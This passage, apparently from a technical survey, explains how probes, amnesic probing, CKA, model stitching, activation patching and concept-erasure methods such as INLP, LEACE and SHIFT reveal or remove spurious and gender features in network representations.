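A frozen probe can also succeed after the representation has changed considerably. Tsatsos measured the direction from the average harmless request to the average harmful one in four language models and in two successors of each. The direction had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC of the frozen probes changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. If the two classes form round clouds of points, a probe should keep cos θ of the separation between them after a rotation of θ. For the successors trained on another model's reasoning, that would be 82% to 86%, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. Part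 of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probe's score.

### Readable but not used

An output layer doesn't have to use everything the encoder represents, so a good probe score for bird type doesn't show that the original predictions relied on the bird.

A probe also does not show where the network went wrong. Even if it recovers the bird type in cases that the network misclassifies, the output layer may not have discarded that information. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example in which the score for "landbird" is always 0, and the score for "waterbird" is −1 for waterbirds and −2 for landbirds. The network never predicts "waterbird", yet every bird's type can be determined from the network's scores. Adding 1.5 to the waterbird score would correct all the predictions.

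Elazar and colleagues' amnesic probing tests use directly, by removing a property from the representation and measuring how the output changes. Their removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), fits a linear probe with weights w and subtracts the part of each vector that the probe uses:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

It then fits another probe to the result and repeats this until no probe does appreciably better than guessing. The control was to remove the same number of random directions. The next table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting words that were visible in its input, which was 94% before any removal.

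| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, property removed | Word prediction, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the effect of removing the property. Removing part-of-speech information from BERT damaged its predictions far more than removing random directions did, so the predictions depended on that information. Phrase starts were easy for a probe to detect, but removing them did no harm.

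The first row is much weaker evidence than it looks. INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions to erase grammatical relations, which would ruin almost any representation. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the test in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. When they used INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of three cases. They also used two more precise methods that remove only 41 directions. Word prediction accuracy fell to 79.5% with one and 86.8% with the other, but stayed near 94% when they removed 41 random directions. BERT does use grammatical relations, but much less than the original result suggested.

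But random directions can't control for correlated features. In the example with clear and unclear birds, the probe for bird type gave the background as much weight as the bird. Removing the probe's direction would reduce both readings to zero for every unclear bird. A network that relied only on the background could then no longer classify those photographs, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that it had used the bird.

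Kumar, Tan and Sharma demonstrated this kind of false alarm. They trained classifiers that didn't use a given concept and then removed the concept with INLP, which should have had no effect. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell to chance whenever the concept and the label were correlated in the data used for removal, but not when they were uncorrelated. Amnesic probing therefore also needs balanced data.

Amnesic probing shows little about the core concept if applied to the final representation. The output layer is linear, so erasing all linear information about the label removes everything that layer could use to predict it, whichever features it relied on before. Removing bird type from an earlier layer, or the background from the final one, is a more useful test.

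The table below lists the conclusions that different probe results support. All rows except the first apply to probes fitted and tested on balanced data.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| High accuracy on skewed data | None about the bird, since the probe may be using the background |
| High accuracy, but an untrained network or simple image statistics do as well | The property is readable, but training needn't have contributed |
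| About the same accuracy as for the pretrained network | The concept is still readable to about the same degree, but the network needn't have learned it from the biased data |
| Higher accuracy than for the pretrained network | Fine-tuning made the concept easier to read |
| Lower accuracy than for the pretrained network, with and without whitening | Fine-tuning probably made the concept harder to read linearly |
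| Linear probe fails, selective nonlinear probe succeeds | The information is there, but a new output layer can't use it |
| Both fail | The concept may be lost from that layer, or the probe may need more data |
| Frozen probe fails, refitted probe succeeds | The concept is readable but encoded differently |
| Label probe and retrained output layer both succeed on the final representation | The label is linearly readable, which is one finding and not two |
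| Removing the property harms predictions more than removing random directions | The network probably used the property, if correlated features were left intact |
| Removing a readable property has no effect | The later layers don't need the linear form of that information |

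## What do comparisons of whole representations show?

Unlike probes, which can only test for labelled properties, similarity measures need no labels. They compare everything two encoders compute for the same images and summarise the result in one number.

Last-layer retraining leaves the encoder unchanged, so the similarity between its representations before and after retraining is always 1. The informative comparisons are among a pretrained network, the same network fine-tuned on biased data, and the same network fine-tuned on balanced data. Any fine-tuning on bird photographs changes the encoder, so the balanced network shows how much change to expect without the bias. A second balanced network, trained with another random seed, shows how much the similarity varies by chance.

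Bangaru, Baru and Chakravarthula (2022), in *Interpreting Bias in the Neural Networks*, compared the layers of ResNets trained on three biased image datasets. They compared layers only within the same network and didn't train any networks on balanced data, so we can't tell which patterns came from the bias.

### Centred kernel alignment

The most common measure is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks. Run the same n images through both networks, write the representations as the rows of two tables X and Y, and subtract the mean from each column. Then

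CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The numerator is large when entries of one representation vary together with entries of the other. The score runs from 0 to 1.

Rotating a representation, reordering its entries or multiplying them all by the same number leaves the CKA score unchanged, but stretching it more in one direction than another changes the score. CKA can therefore show that two representations match when one is a rotation of the other, whereas a frozen probe might fail on the rotated one.

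Kornblith and colleagues chose these properties deliberately. A measure that ignored every invertible linear transformation would give the same score to all representations with as many independent entries as there are images, because such a transformation could move the images into any arrangement. For ResNet-50, this would happen with any set of 2,048 images or fewer.

For a small example, take a network with two entries, a bird reading of ±1 and a background reading of ±3, and test it on one photograph of each combination. The readings are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 9. If a second network has the same readings at different strengths, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of variances. If the second network has lost the bird, for instance, the score is

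(1 · 0 + 9 · 9) / (√(1² + 9²) · √(0² + 9²)) = 0.994

| Second network | Variances of bird and background | CKA | Is the bird still readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same entries in reverse order | 1 and 9 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Background reading shrunk to ±1 | 1 and 1 | 0.78 | Yes |
| Bird reading deleted | 0 and 9 | 0.99 | No |

The score barely falls when the representation loses the core concept completely. It falls much further when the background becomes less dominant, a change that loses no information and might even be an improvement.

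CKA also depends on the test images, and skewed ones can make two networks look similar when they have no feature in common. Suppose one network represents only the bird and another only the background. Their CKA is 0 on balanced images. If the background matches the bird in 95% of images and the classes are equal in size, the two features have a correlation of 0.9 and the CKA is 0.9², or 0.81.

### Misleading scores

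Using too few images inflates the CKA score. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out that even for random, unrelated data, CKA approaches 1 as the number of entries in each representation grows relative to the number of images. For two representations of random noise, each with p entries, the score over n images is roughly p / (n + p). With 2,048 entries, that is 0.80 for 500 images and 0.17 for 10,000. The error is usually smaller for real representations because they vary mainly in fewer directions. A debiased version of CKA corrects it. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), most versions of CKA became stable at about 10,000 ImageNet images, more than twice the size of the Waterbirds training set.

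Noise can also lower the score. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that if one network has an exact copy of another's representation plus strong, irrelevant noise in many other directions, CKA falls to around √(k/n) or less, where k is the number of dimensions in the original representation.

Similarity measures can also be insensitive in real networks, as they were to the bird in the toy example. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted directions from BERT's last layer, starting with those along which its activations varied least. They recorded when each measure's score changed by more than the difference between two BERTs pretrained with different seeds. Before any deletion, a probe classified the sentiment of sentences with 80% accuracy, compared with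 50% for guessing.

| Measure | Directions deleted before it registered the change | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted canonical correlation | About 55% | 75% |

The Procrustes distance rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible, then measures the remaining distance. The third measure detects deletions soonest, but it is too sensitive to random seeds, and it scores the same layer of two BERTs as less alike than distant layers of one BERT. Ding and colleagues found the Procrustes distance the most consistent overall, but it doesn't solve the problem in the toy example. When both representations are scaled to the same size, so that the distance can range from 0 to 2, it is 0.10 when the bird disappears and 0.21 when the background shrinks.

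These measures can still detect some differences in how much models rely on a spurious feature. Ding and colleagues compared 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned on MultiNLI with different seeds. On sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on word overlap, the copies' accuracy ranged from almost 0 to nearly 60%. The less a copy's representations resembled those of the most accurate copy, the worse it tended to do. The rank correlation was 0.46 for CKA and 0.55 for Procrustes, even though the representations came from ordinary sentences. On two other tests with unusual sentences, every correlation was below 0.25.

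A low CKA score doesn't necessarily mean that what a network can do has changed. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022), Davari, Horoi and colleagues took a network's representations of 10,000 photographs and moved some representations further from the others without crossing any class boundary. CKA with the original representations fell towards 0, although the same linear classifier was over 90% accurate on both sets. Moving the representation of a single photograph far enough also lowered the score drastically. Training a classifier tends to push classes apart, so a drop in CKA after fine-tuning may partly reflect better separation between classes.

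Davari and colleagues then trained a network to change the CKA scores between its own layers while keeping its outputs the same. Making all the layers look alike lowered accuracy only from 85.9% to 85.5%, and making them look as different as possible lowered it to 85.4%. They also made the chart of similarities between layers resemble a Christmas tree. Ordinary training doesn't aim to change CKA scores. They recommend using several measures and working out what kind of similarity each one captures, rather than abandoning CKA.

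### Easy features take up more of the representation

CKA gives more weight to high-variance directions, but important features often don't have high variance, as Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) show in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained small networks on 32-bit strings to compute two unrelated features, each with its own output. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly. Yet *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of these experiments, says that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the hard one for only about 5%.

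If each feature had its own direction, deleting the hard feature from such a network would leave a CKA of at least 0.995 with the original.

One reason for the imbalance is that networks learn easy features sooner. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Another reason is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, which spreads the feature's variance over different patterns. Features present in 10% of the examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half.

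These imbalances distort comparisons between networks. Lampinen and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, a method related to CKA that compares the distances between examples. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. In some cases, networks trained on the same hard features looked less like each other than like networks trained only on easy features.

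If the background is easier to learn than the bird, a biased and a balanced network could get a high similarity score because both represent backgrounds strongly, even if only the balanced one represents the bird well. But easier features don't always take up more of the variance in a representation. When Lampinen and colleagues trained ResNets to classify an object's colour, texture and shape, shape took up the most variance, although it was the slowest to learn. With three objects in the image and two-way labels, colour and texture took up more than shape.

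The tendency of probes to favour high-variance features, described earlier, also appeared here. Lampinen and colleagues fitted new classifiers to these representations, using a label that both features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one.

### How fine-tuning changes the layers

Similarity scores are more useful for finding where a network changed. Goerttler and Obermayer (2022), in *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations*, pretrained a small image network on ten classes of photographs, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 images and measured the change in each layer with CKA. The early layers hardly changed when the images were the same kind of photographs with correct labels. They changed somewhat more when the task was to read house numbers, and most when the labels were random. After fine-tuning on random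 labels, the representations resembled those of the untrained network more than those of the pretrained network.

Goerttler and Obermayer conclude that fine-tuning "unlearns" pretrained structure that the new task can't use. This agrees with the earlier evidence that wrong labels can damage an encoder, but CKA can't distinguish lost information from rearranged information. Distinguishing them would require refitting probes for the original classes. Goerttler and Obermayer also found that early layers change less than later ones even when a network trains from random weights, so a small change in the early layers is weak evidence that fine-tuning preserved pretrained structure.

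Successful fine-tuning often changes representations substantially. In *Pre-trained Models Succeed in Medical Imaging with Representation Similarity Degradation* (2025), similarity to the pretrained network fell sharply early in fine-tuning on skin lesions. It ended below 0.45 for DINOv2 and below 0.4 for two other models. *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (2021) reports that the later layers of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, became highly dissimilar to every layer of the pretrained model. Yet two fine-tuning runs with different seeds produced similar later layers, so the change was largely systematic.

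### Traces in activation differences

Instead of reducing two representations to a score, we can subtract one from the other and examine the difference. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) does this for language models fine-tuned on a single subject. The method runs 10,000 unrelated web texts through the model before and after fine-tuning and averages

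δⱼ = (activations after fine-tuning) − (activations before)

at each of the first five positions j in the text, using a layer halfway through the model.

To interpret δⱼ, the researchers insert it into a short prompt and see which words the model predicts. They also add it to the model's activations while the model writes. One model, fine-tuned on documents containing false facts about baking, predicted words such as "Culinary". With δⱼ added, the same model wrote about baking cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. Across 33 fine-tuned models, an AI agent with access to such results was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the fine-tuning than agents that could only chat with the models.

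CKA would miss a trace like this if it were a constant shift, because CKA subtracts each column's mean, which removes anything that is the same for every input. The trace also affects behaviour, since removing it made the models worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. The researchers suspect that it comes from overfitting to whatever all the fine-tuning examples have in common. Mixing in ordinary pretraining text mostly removed the trace.

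A similar test for Waterbirds would average the differences over photographs without birds. This average would reflect everything common in the fine-tuning images, including both birds and water, so researchers would need to compare it with the same average for a network fine-tuned on balanced data.

### Model stitching

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. It joins the early layers of network A to the later layers of network B with a linear map T, called the stitch:

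output = B's later layers (T · A's early layers (image))

Both networks stay frozen and only T is trained. If the hybrid is at least as accurate as B alone, researchers usually call the two networks compatible at that layer. To test for the core concept, A could be the biased network and B the balanced one. (Results for stitched language models come later.)

At the last layer, training T amounts to retraining A's output layer, because B's output layer applied after T is another linear layer on A's representation.

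Successful stitching at earlier layers can be misleading. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained network B to recognise greyscale handwritten digits, with 99.0% accuracy, and network A to recognise plain patches of colour. They then trained the stitch on the colour patches alone, assigning each colour a digit. The hybrid was 100% accurate at every layer they tried, although the images contained no digits.

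They also replaced A with clusters of random noise, one for each class. When they stitched the noise into the later layers of an ImageNet network, accuracy was as high as 100%, compared with the network's usual 76.1%. The stitch only has to move each cluster to a place that B assigns to the right class, whatever originally distinguished the clusters. On skewed bird photographs, a stitch could map A's representation of water to one that B classifies as a waterbird.

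Failure is ambiguous too. Smith and colleagues note that there may be no suitable linear map, or training may simply not have found it.

One remedy is to train T to reproduce B's own activations instead of the correct labels. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) finds that stitches trained on labels feed B activations very unlike those it normally receives, and can make a layer appear more similar to other layers than to itself. Matching activations avoids this, but it still requires balanced images. If the background matches the bird in 95% of images, a stitch could reproduce 81% of the variance in B's bird reading from A's background reading alone.

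In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) propose a way to test whether B relies on features that A doesn't represent. They start from random noise and adjust it until A represents it almost exactly as it represents a real image. If A represents only water, for example, the artificial image needn't contain a bird. They then train the stitch on these artificial images to reproduce B's responses to them, and test the hybrid on real images. If B relies on a feature that A doesn't represent, B responds differently to the artificial images than to the real ones, so the stitch learns the wrong mapping. In their experiments, this method distinguished networks that relied on different cues but that ordinary stitching had rated as similar.

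### Activation patching

Activation patching runs a single network on two images, copies some activations from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. If copying only the bird information changes the output, the later layers use that information.

In the earlier two-feature example, the original output layer gave the bird a weight of 2.197 and the background a weight of 2.944. Retraining reduced the background's weight to zero. The table shows the score for a landbird on land after we replace one of its readings with the corresponding reading from a waterbird on water. A positive score means "waterbird".

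| Reading copied in | Original layer | Retrained layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5.141 | −2.197 |
| Bird | −0.747 | 2.197 |
| Background | 0.747 | −2.197 |

The original layer's predicted class changes when we copy the background but not when we copy the bird, and the reverse is true for the retrained layer. As with edited images, the score shows more than the predicted class, since copying the bird still raised the original layer's score by 4.394. We could have calculated these results from the output weights. Patching is more useful in earlier layers, where the effect on the output isn't a simple sum.

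Copying the whole final representation from one image to another makes their outputs identical whichever features the network uses, so it can't show which ones it uses. Copying only the component along a direction found by a probe may transfer some information about the background along with the bird. Even copying only the information about the bird can create a combination of activations that the network rarely or never produces. For instance, if a later neuron responds only when bird and background don't match, copying in a mismatched bird will activate it, and the change in output will be partly due to the mismatch.

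A useful control is to check that other outputs stay the same. Lampinen and colleagues did this for a related intervention in their network for easy and hard features. They calculated the average difference in activations between examples with and without a feature, then added it to or subtracted it from each test example's representation. This reversed the network's answer about that feature on every example, and only extremely large changes affected its answers about the other feature. The hard feature required a smaller change than the easy one because it accounted for less of the variance in the representations.

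## Does the bias stay inside the network after its outputs are corrected?

Because the encoder is frozen, a probe that predicted land or water with 95% accuracy before the repair will be equally accurate on the same images afterwards. In the earlier two-feature example, the repair reduced the weight on the background reading from 2.944 to zero, but the reading is still an entry in the vector.

If changing the background changed the network's predictions, the encoder's representation must have contained information about the background, because the output layer receives only that representation.

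### When the leftover information matters

If someone fits another output layer to the skewed photographs, logistic regression will again give a weight of 2.944. The bias can also return when someone reuses the encoder for another task. Suppose a team wants to sort birds by diet, and most of its photographs of fish-eating birds show them over water. The new output layer may rely on water even though the repaired network no longer did.

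Further fine-tuning can also bring the bias back. After the repair, the example's weights are 2.197 on the bird reading and zero on the background. If training continues on skewed data, the push on each weight is the network's remaining error multiplied by +1 where the reading matches the label and −1 where it doesn't, averaged over the images. The error is 0.1 on the 90% of images where the bird reading is right and 0.9 on the other 10%, so the pushes are

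bird: 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

background: 0.18 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.162

Here 0.18 is the average error. Training initially leaves the bird's weight alone and increases the background's.

A shift in the data matters less if the background's weight is zero, because the network's predictions then don't depend on how often bird and background match. But an output layer may instead cancel the background by subtracting an entry that holds s from one that holds c + s. If new photographs show snow and only one of those entries responds to it, the cancellation fails. This follows from the arithmetic, and the experiments described below don't test it.

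Leftover information also matters when people share representations. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) consider hospitals that compute vectors from chest X-rays and exchange those instead of the images. A recipient meant to use the vectors only to detect a collapsed lung might also infer which patients had a chest tube.

### The case for leaving it alone

If the output layer doesn't use the background and nobody reuses the encoder, the background information left in the encoder has no effect. It may also be useful. An encoder that couldn't distinguish water from land couldn't help sort photographs by habitat. Mendelson and Belinkov make a similar point about negation words, which mislead networks on some datasets but which a language model needs in order to understand sentences.

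Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) argue in *Fairness via Representation Neutralization* that suppressing a protected attribute in the encoder may remove information the task needs, and that removing all traces of the attribute is hard anyway.

Removing more of the protected attribute from a network's internal representation also doesn't guarantee fairer outputs. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021) compares iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the removal method described earlier, with adversarial training, which trains the encoder against a second network that is trained to predict the protected attribute. A classifier predicted the attribute from the final representation with 66.6% accuracy after INLP and 84.3% after adversarial training. Yet the gap between groups in the true positive rate (the share of a class's members that the network classifies correctly)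 was 25.1 points with INLP and 13.0 with adversarial training.

According to *The Birth of Bias* (2022), editing a representation can repair biased behaviour only if that representation causes the behaviour. In the small language model studied, editing the input embeddings changed the bias in later tasks.

### Gender in word embeddings

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, gave an early warning that a repair can hide a bias without removing it. They studied word embeddings, which give each word a fixed vector. Earlier researchers had measured a word's gender bias as

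w · (he − she)

where each word stands for its vector, and had made this zero for words that aren't inherently gendered.

Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words with the strongest original bias, half in each direction. They trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of them to predict the direction of the bias and tested it on the other 4,000. Its accuracy was 98.3% on the original vectors and 88.9% on the corrected ones. Accuracy was 96.5% with another method, which trains the embeddings to concentrate gender in one entry and then discards that entry.

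The information remains because removing one direction hardly changes the distances between most words. "Nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". These tests used the most biased words, so they probably overstate how easily a classifier could recover gender associations across the whole vocabulary.

### More robust models with a more readable bias

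One might expect training the whole network against a bias to clear it from the encoder. In 2021, Mendelson and Belinkov found that it often did the opposite. They fine-tuned BERT on sentence pairs with several methods that discourage shortcuts. In one, a weak model learns the shortcut, and the main model's loss on each example is then multiplied by

(1 − p)^γ

where p is the probability the weak model gives to the correct label. Examples that the shortcut solves therefore count for less.

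On MultiNLI pairs where word overlap is misleading, this method raised accuracy from 38.9% to 75.3%. But it also made word overlap easier for a probe to extract from the representation. Compression, which is higher when extraction is easier, rose from 3.2 to 4.8. Increasing γ, which discourages the shortcut more strongly, made word overlap even easier to extract.

Robustness and readability were positively correlated in six of the seven combinations of dataset and bias, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.76. Each correlation came from only six to eight models. Two methods were exceptions on SNLI, another set of sentence pairs, where they made models more robust to overlap but made overlap slightly harder to read.

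A possible explanation is that a network has to detect overlap to treat overlapping pairs more carefully, in which case a readable bias could be part of how the repair works. Probes for nine other linguistic properties showed little change, so the robust models hadn't become easier to read in general.

### Refitting the output layer to biased data

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, tested directly whether leftover information can restore a bias. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to predict people's professions from Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions.

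They tried three changes to the training data. Subsampling and oversampling gave each profession equal numbers of men and women, and scrubbing deleted first names and words such as "she" and "husband". They then froze each encoder and fitted a new output layer to the original, unbalanced biographies.

Output bias is measured here as the correlation, across professions, between the percentage of women in a profession and the gap between women's and men's true positive rates. A high correlation means that the network favours whichever gender is more common in a profession.

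| Training data for the encoder | Compression of gender | Output bias before refitting | Output bias after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling more than halved the output bias, but most of the removed bias returned when a new output layer was trained. Orgad and colleagues call such a repair superficial. They consider scrubbing more thorough, because gender became much harder to read from the encoder and little bias returned with a new output layer. By this measure, though, scrubbing had reduced the bias only slightly, and the two encoders ended up almost equally biased.

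The result also depends on the measure. Another measure compares how often the network's predicted professions are correct for women and for men. It was 9.45 with the original data and 1.22 with subsampling, and it rose only to 1.32 after refitting.

Some repairs held up better after refitting. The second task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and bias was the difference in score between sentences that fit gender stereotypes and sentences that contradict them. Adding training examples with the genders swapped reduced this difference from 6.6 to 2.3 points. After refitting, the difference was 3.7 points, compared with 6.1 for the ordinary encoder. Gender had also become harder to read from the representation.

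Orgad and colleagues also tested a version of the output-layer repair, in which they froze the pretrained RoBERTa and trained only an output layer on the subsampled biographies. The correlation was just 0.15, although gender was far easier to read from this encoder (compression of 10.12) than from any of the fine-tuned ones. A linear layer can evidently produce much less biased outputs from a representation full of gender information, as long as its own training data is balanced.

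### Gender encoding, layer by layer

*Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) used the same biographies to measure how easily gender could be read from each layer of several pretrained models. Readability fell through the early and middle layers, then rose sharply to a peak in the last layer.

Most corrections made after pretraining had little effect on compression. In a large version of BERT, further training on text with altered gender words lowered compression in the last layer from 23.1 to 20.3. Using such text from the start of pretraining lowered it to 12.0. In a smaller version, further training with more dropout (randomly switching off neurons) raised it from 23.5 to 24.6.

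Ordinary fine-tuning to predict professions had a far larger effect, making gender much less readable, especially in the last layers. Gender was often less readable than in networks that had started from random weights. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar therefore suggest that much of the bias in fine-tuned models may come from the output layer.

This evidence is indirect, because they didn't retrain the output layers to see whether the bias disappeared. Orgad and colleagues' results also show that bias can return even when gender is hard to read from the encoder. Their subsampled encoder had a lower compression than an untrained network (3.57 against 5.61), yet it held enough information about gender for a new output layer to restore most of the bias.

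Fine-tuning made gender harder to read from the network here, but it made word overlap easier to read in Mendelson and Belinkov's experiments. The difference may come from how much each feature helps with the training task. Word overlap strongly predicts the label in MultiNLI, whereas gender only weakly predicts which of 28 professions someone has.

### Training on averaged representations

Some repairs change the representation that reaches the output layer. The mildest does so only during training. Du and colleagues freeze the biased encoder, take two examples with the same label but different protected attributes, and average their representations:

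z = (z₁ + z₂) / 2

They then train the classifier on z to match the average of the original network's two predictions. In the two-feature example, a waterbird on water is (+1, +1) and a waterbird on land is (+1, −1), so their average is (+1, 0), which keeps the bird feature and cancels the background.

This alone doesn't guarantee that the classifier will ignore backgrounds. If the background entry is always zero in training, its weight has no effect on the loss, so a weight that starts above zero stays there and affects predictions on real photographs. Du and colleagues therefore also penalize any change in the prediction as the mix moves from equal parts towards one of the two examples. This shift changes the background entry, so the penalty pushes that entry's weight towards zero.

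The method is another way to fit the layers after the encoder, and Du and colleagues report that it reduces discrimination with little loss of accuracy. It can also work without labels for the protected attribute, by guessing them from the confidence of a deliberately biased network. But the encoder keeps all its information, so an output layer trained later could use that information again.

### Erasing a concept

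Concept erasure edits the representation permanently. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced INLP for this purpose in *Null It Out* (2020). They applied it to an encoder's output, kept the encoder frozen and fitted a new output layer to the edited vectors.

With 300 probes and a BERT that had not been fine-tuned, this reduced the typical gap in true positive rates on Bias in Bios from 0.184 to 0.095, while accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. Accuracy fell more when the attribute and label were strongly correlated. In a test on the sentiment of tweets, the attribute was whether the writer used African American or Standard American English. Accuracy fell from 76% to 75% when both groups were equally common in each class, but from 84% to 67% when one group wrote 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones.

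Removing hundreds of directions is often unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) finds that removing a single well-chosen direction keeps linear classifiers from recovering the protected attribute about as well as many rounds of INLP, and changes the rest of the representation less.

*LEACE* (2023) explains why. No linear classifier can do better than a constant guess, as measured by any convex loss, exactly when the average representation is the same for every value of the attribute. A linear classifier's average score is its score for the average vector, so equal averages leave it nothing to work with. The smallest edit that achieves this is

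r(h) = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

where μ is the mean of the representations and Σ is their covariance matrix. The formula subtracts the mean, whitens the result and uses the projection P to pick out the part that correlates with the attribute. It then reverses the whitening and subtracts that part from h. For an attribute with two values, P covers only one direction.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers on the data used to fit the edit. Suppose an entry in the representation is always 0 for land backgrounds and equally often +1 or −1 for water backgrounds. Its average is 0 for both, but its square is 0 for land and 1 for water, so a nonlinear classifier can still identify the background. This also happens in practice. After Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural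 network still reached 85.0%.

For a single task, erasure can't do anything that a new output layer couldn't, because a linear edit followed by a linear layer is equivalent to a single linear layer. Erasure helps when more linear layers are added later, because they can't easily recover the attribute from the edited vectors, but anyone with access to the encoder can leave out the edit.

### When erasure conflicts with the task

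In the skewed two-feature data, the bird and background readings have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Using the LEACE formula to erase the background therefore removes the background entry and also subtracts 0.72 times the background reading from the bird entry.

| Photograph, if the encoder reads the bird correctly | c − 0.72s |
|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.28 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.72 |
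| Landbird on water | −1.72 |
| Landbird on land | −0.28 |

Over the whole dataset, the average is zero on both backgrounds, as the guarantee requires. But among waterbirds that the encoder encodes correctly, a cut-off at 1 perfectly separates water backgrounds from land backgrounds. The two most common kinds of photograph now lie close together on either side of zero, so a little noise would cause many errors.

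He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable when label and attribute are correlated. Suppose the background were unreadable within each bird type. Waterbirds would then have the same average m₁ on both backgrounds, and landbirds would have the same average m₀. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of those on land, so the overall averages would be

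water: 0.85m₁ + 0.15m₀

land: 0.016m₁ + 0.984m₀

These can be equal only if m₁ = m₀, in which case no linear classifier can tell the bird types apart. Erasure over the whole dataset must therefore either remove the linear information about the label or leave the attribute readable within the classes.

In tests on 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, attributes remained readable within classes after LEACE for all four image encoders. He and colleagues propose a version that equalises the averages within each class instead. In the example, it would keep the information about the bird and remove only the separate information about the background. One could still guess the background from the bird, but no better than someone who knew the label. On chest X-rays, their version recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE. Ravfogel and colleagues had already tried something similar, fitting each INLP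 probe to people from a single profession.

### Removing features by hand

All these methods need labels, or at least guesses, for the attribute. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) developed SHIFT for cases where an unlabelled spurious feature matches the label perfectly. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M, a small language model, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. DFR can't work with this data because it contains no male nurses or female professors.

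SHIFT uses sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations as a sum of a small number of features that people can often interpret. Marks and colleagues identified 67 important features by estimating how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's loss. They inspected the texts that activated each one, judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, and fixed those at zero. The table shows results on a balanced test set. "Matches gender" is how often the predicted profession is the one that went with the person's gender in training.

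| | Accuracy | Matches gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The retraining in the third row used the same completely skewed biographies as before, but the reliance on gender didn't return, whereas refitting to skewed data restored most of the bias in Orgad and colleagues' experiment. Keeping the gender features at zero seems to have left little gender information for the retraining to use. But the 52% describes only the predictions, so a probe trained to find gender might still succeed.

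The method depends on features that people can understand. When Marks and colleagues tried it with individual neurons, they could interpret almost none of them and gave up. The autoencoders also failed to capture 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, where some gender information could remain. The test was also easy, since a small model only had to choose between two professions. Researchers can also ablate unwanted concepts during fine-tuning, which the next section covers.

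### Pruning the encoder

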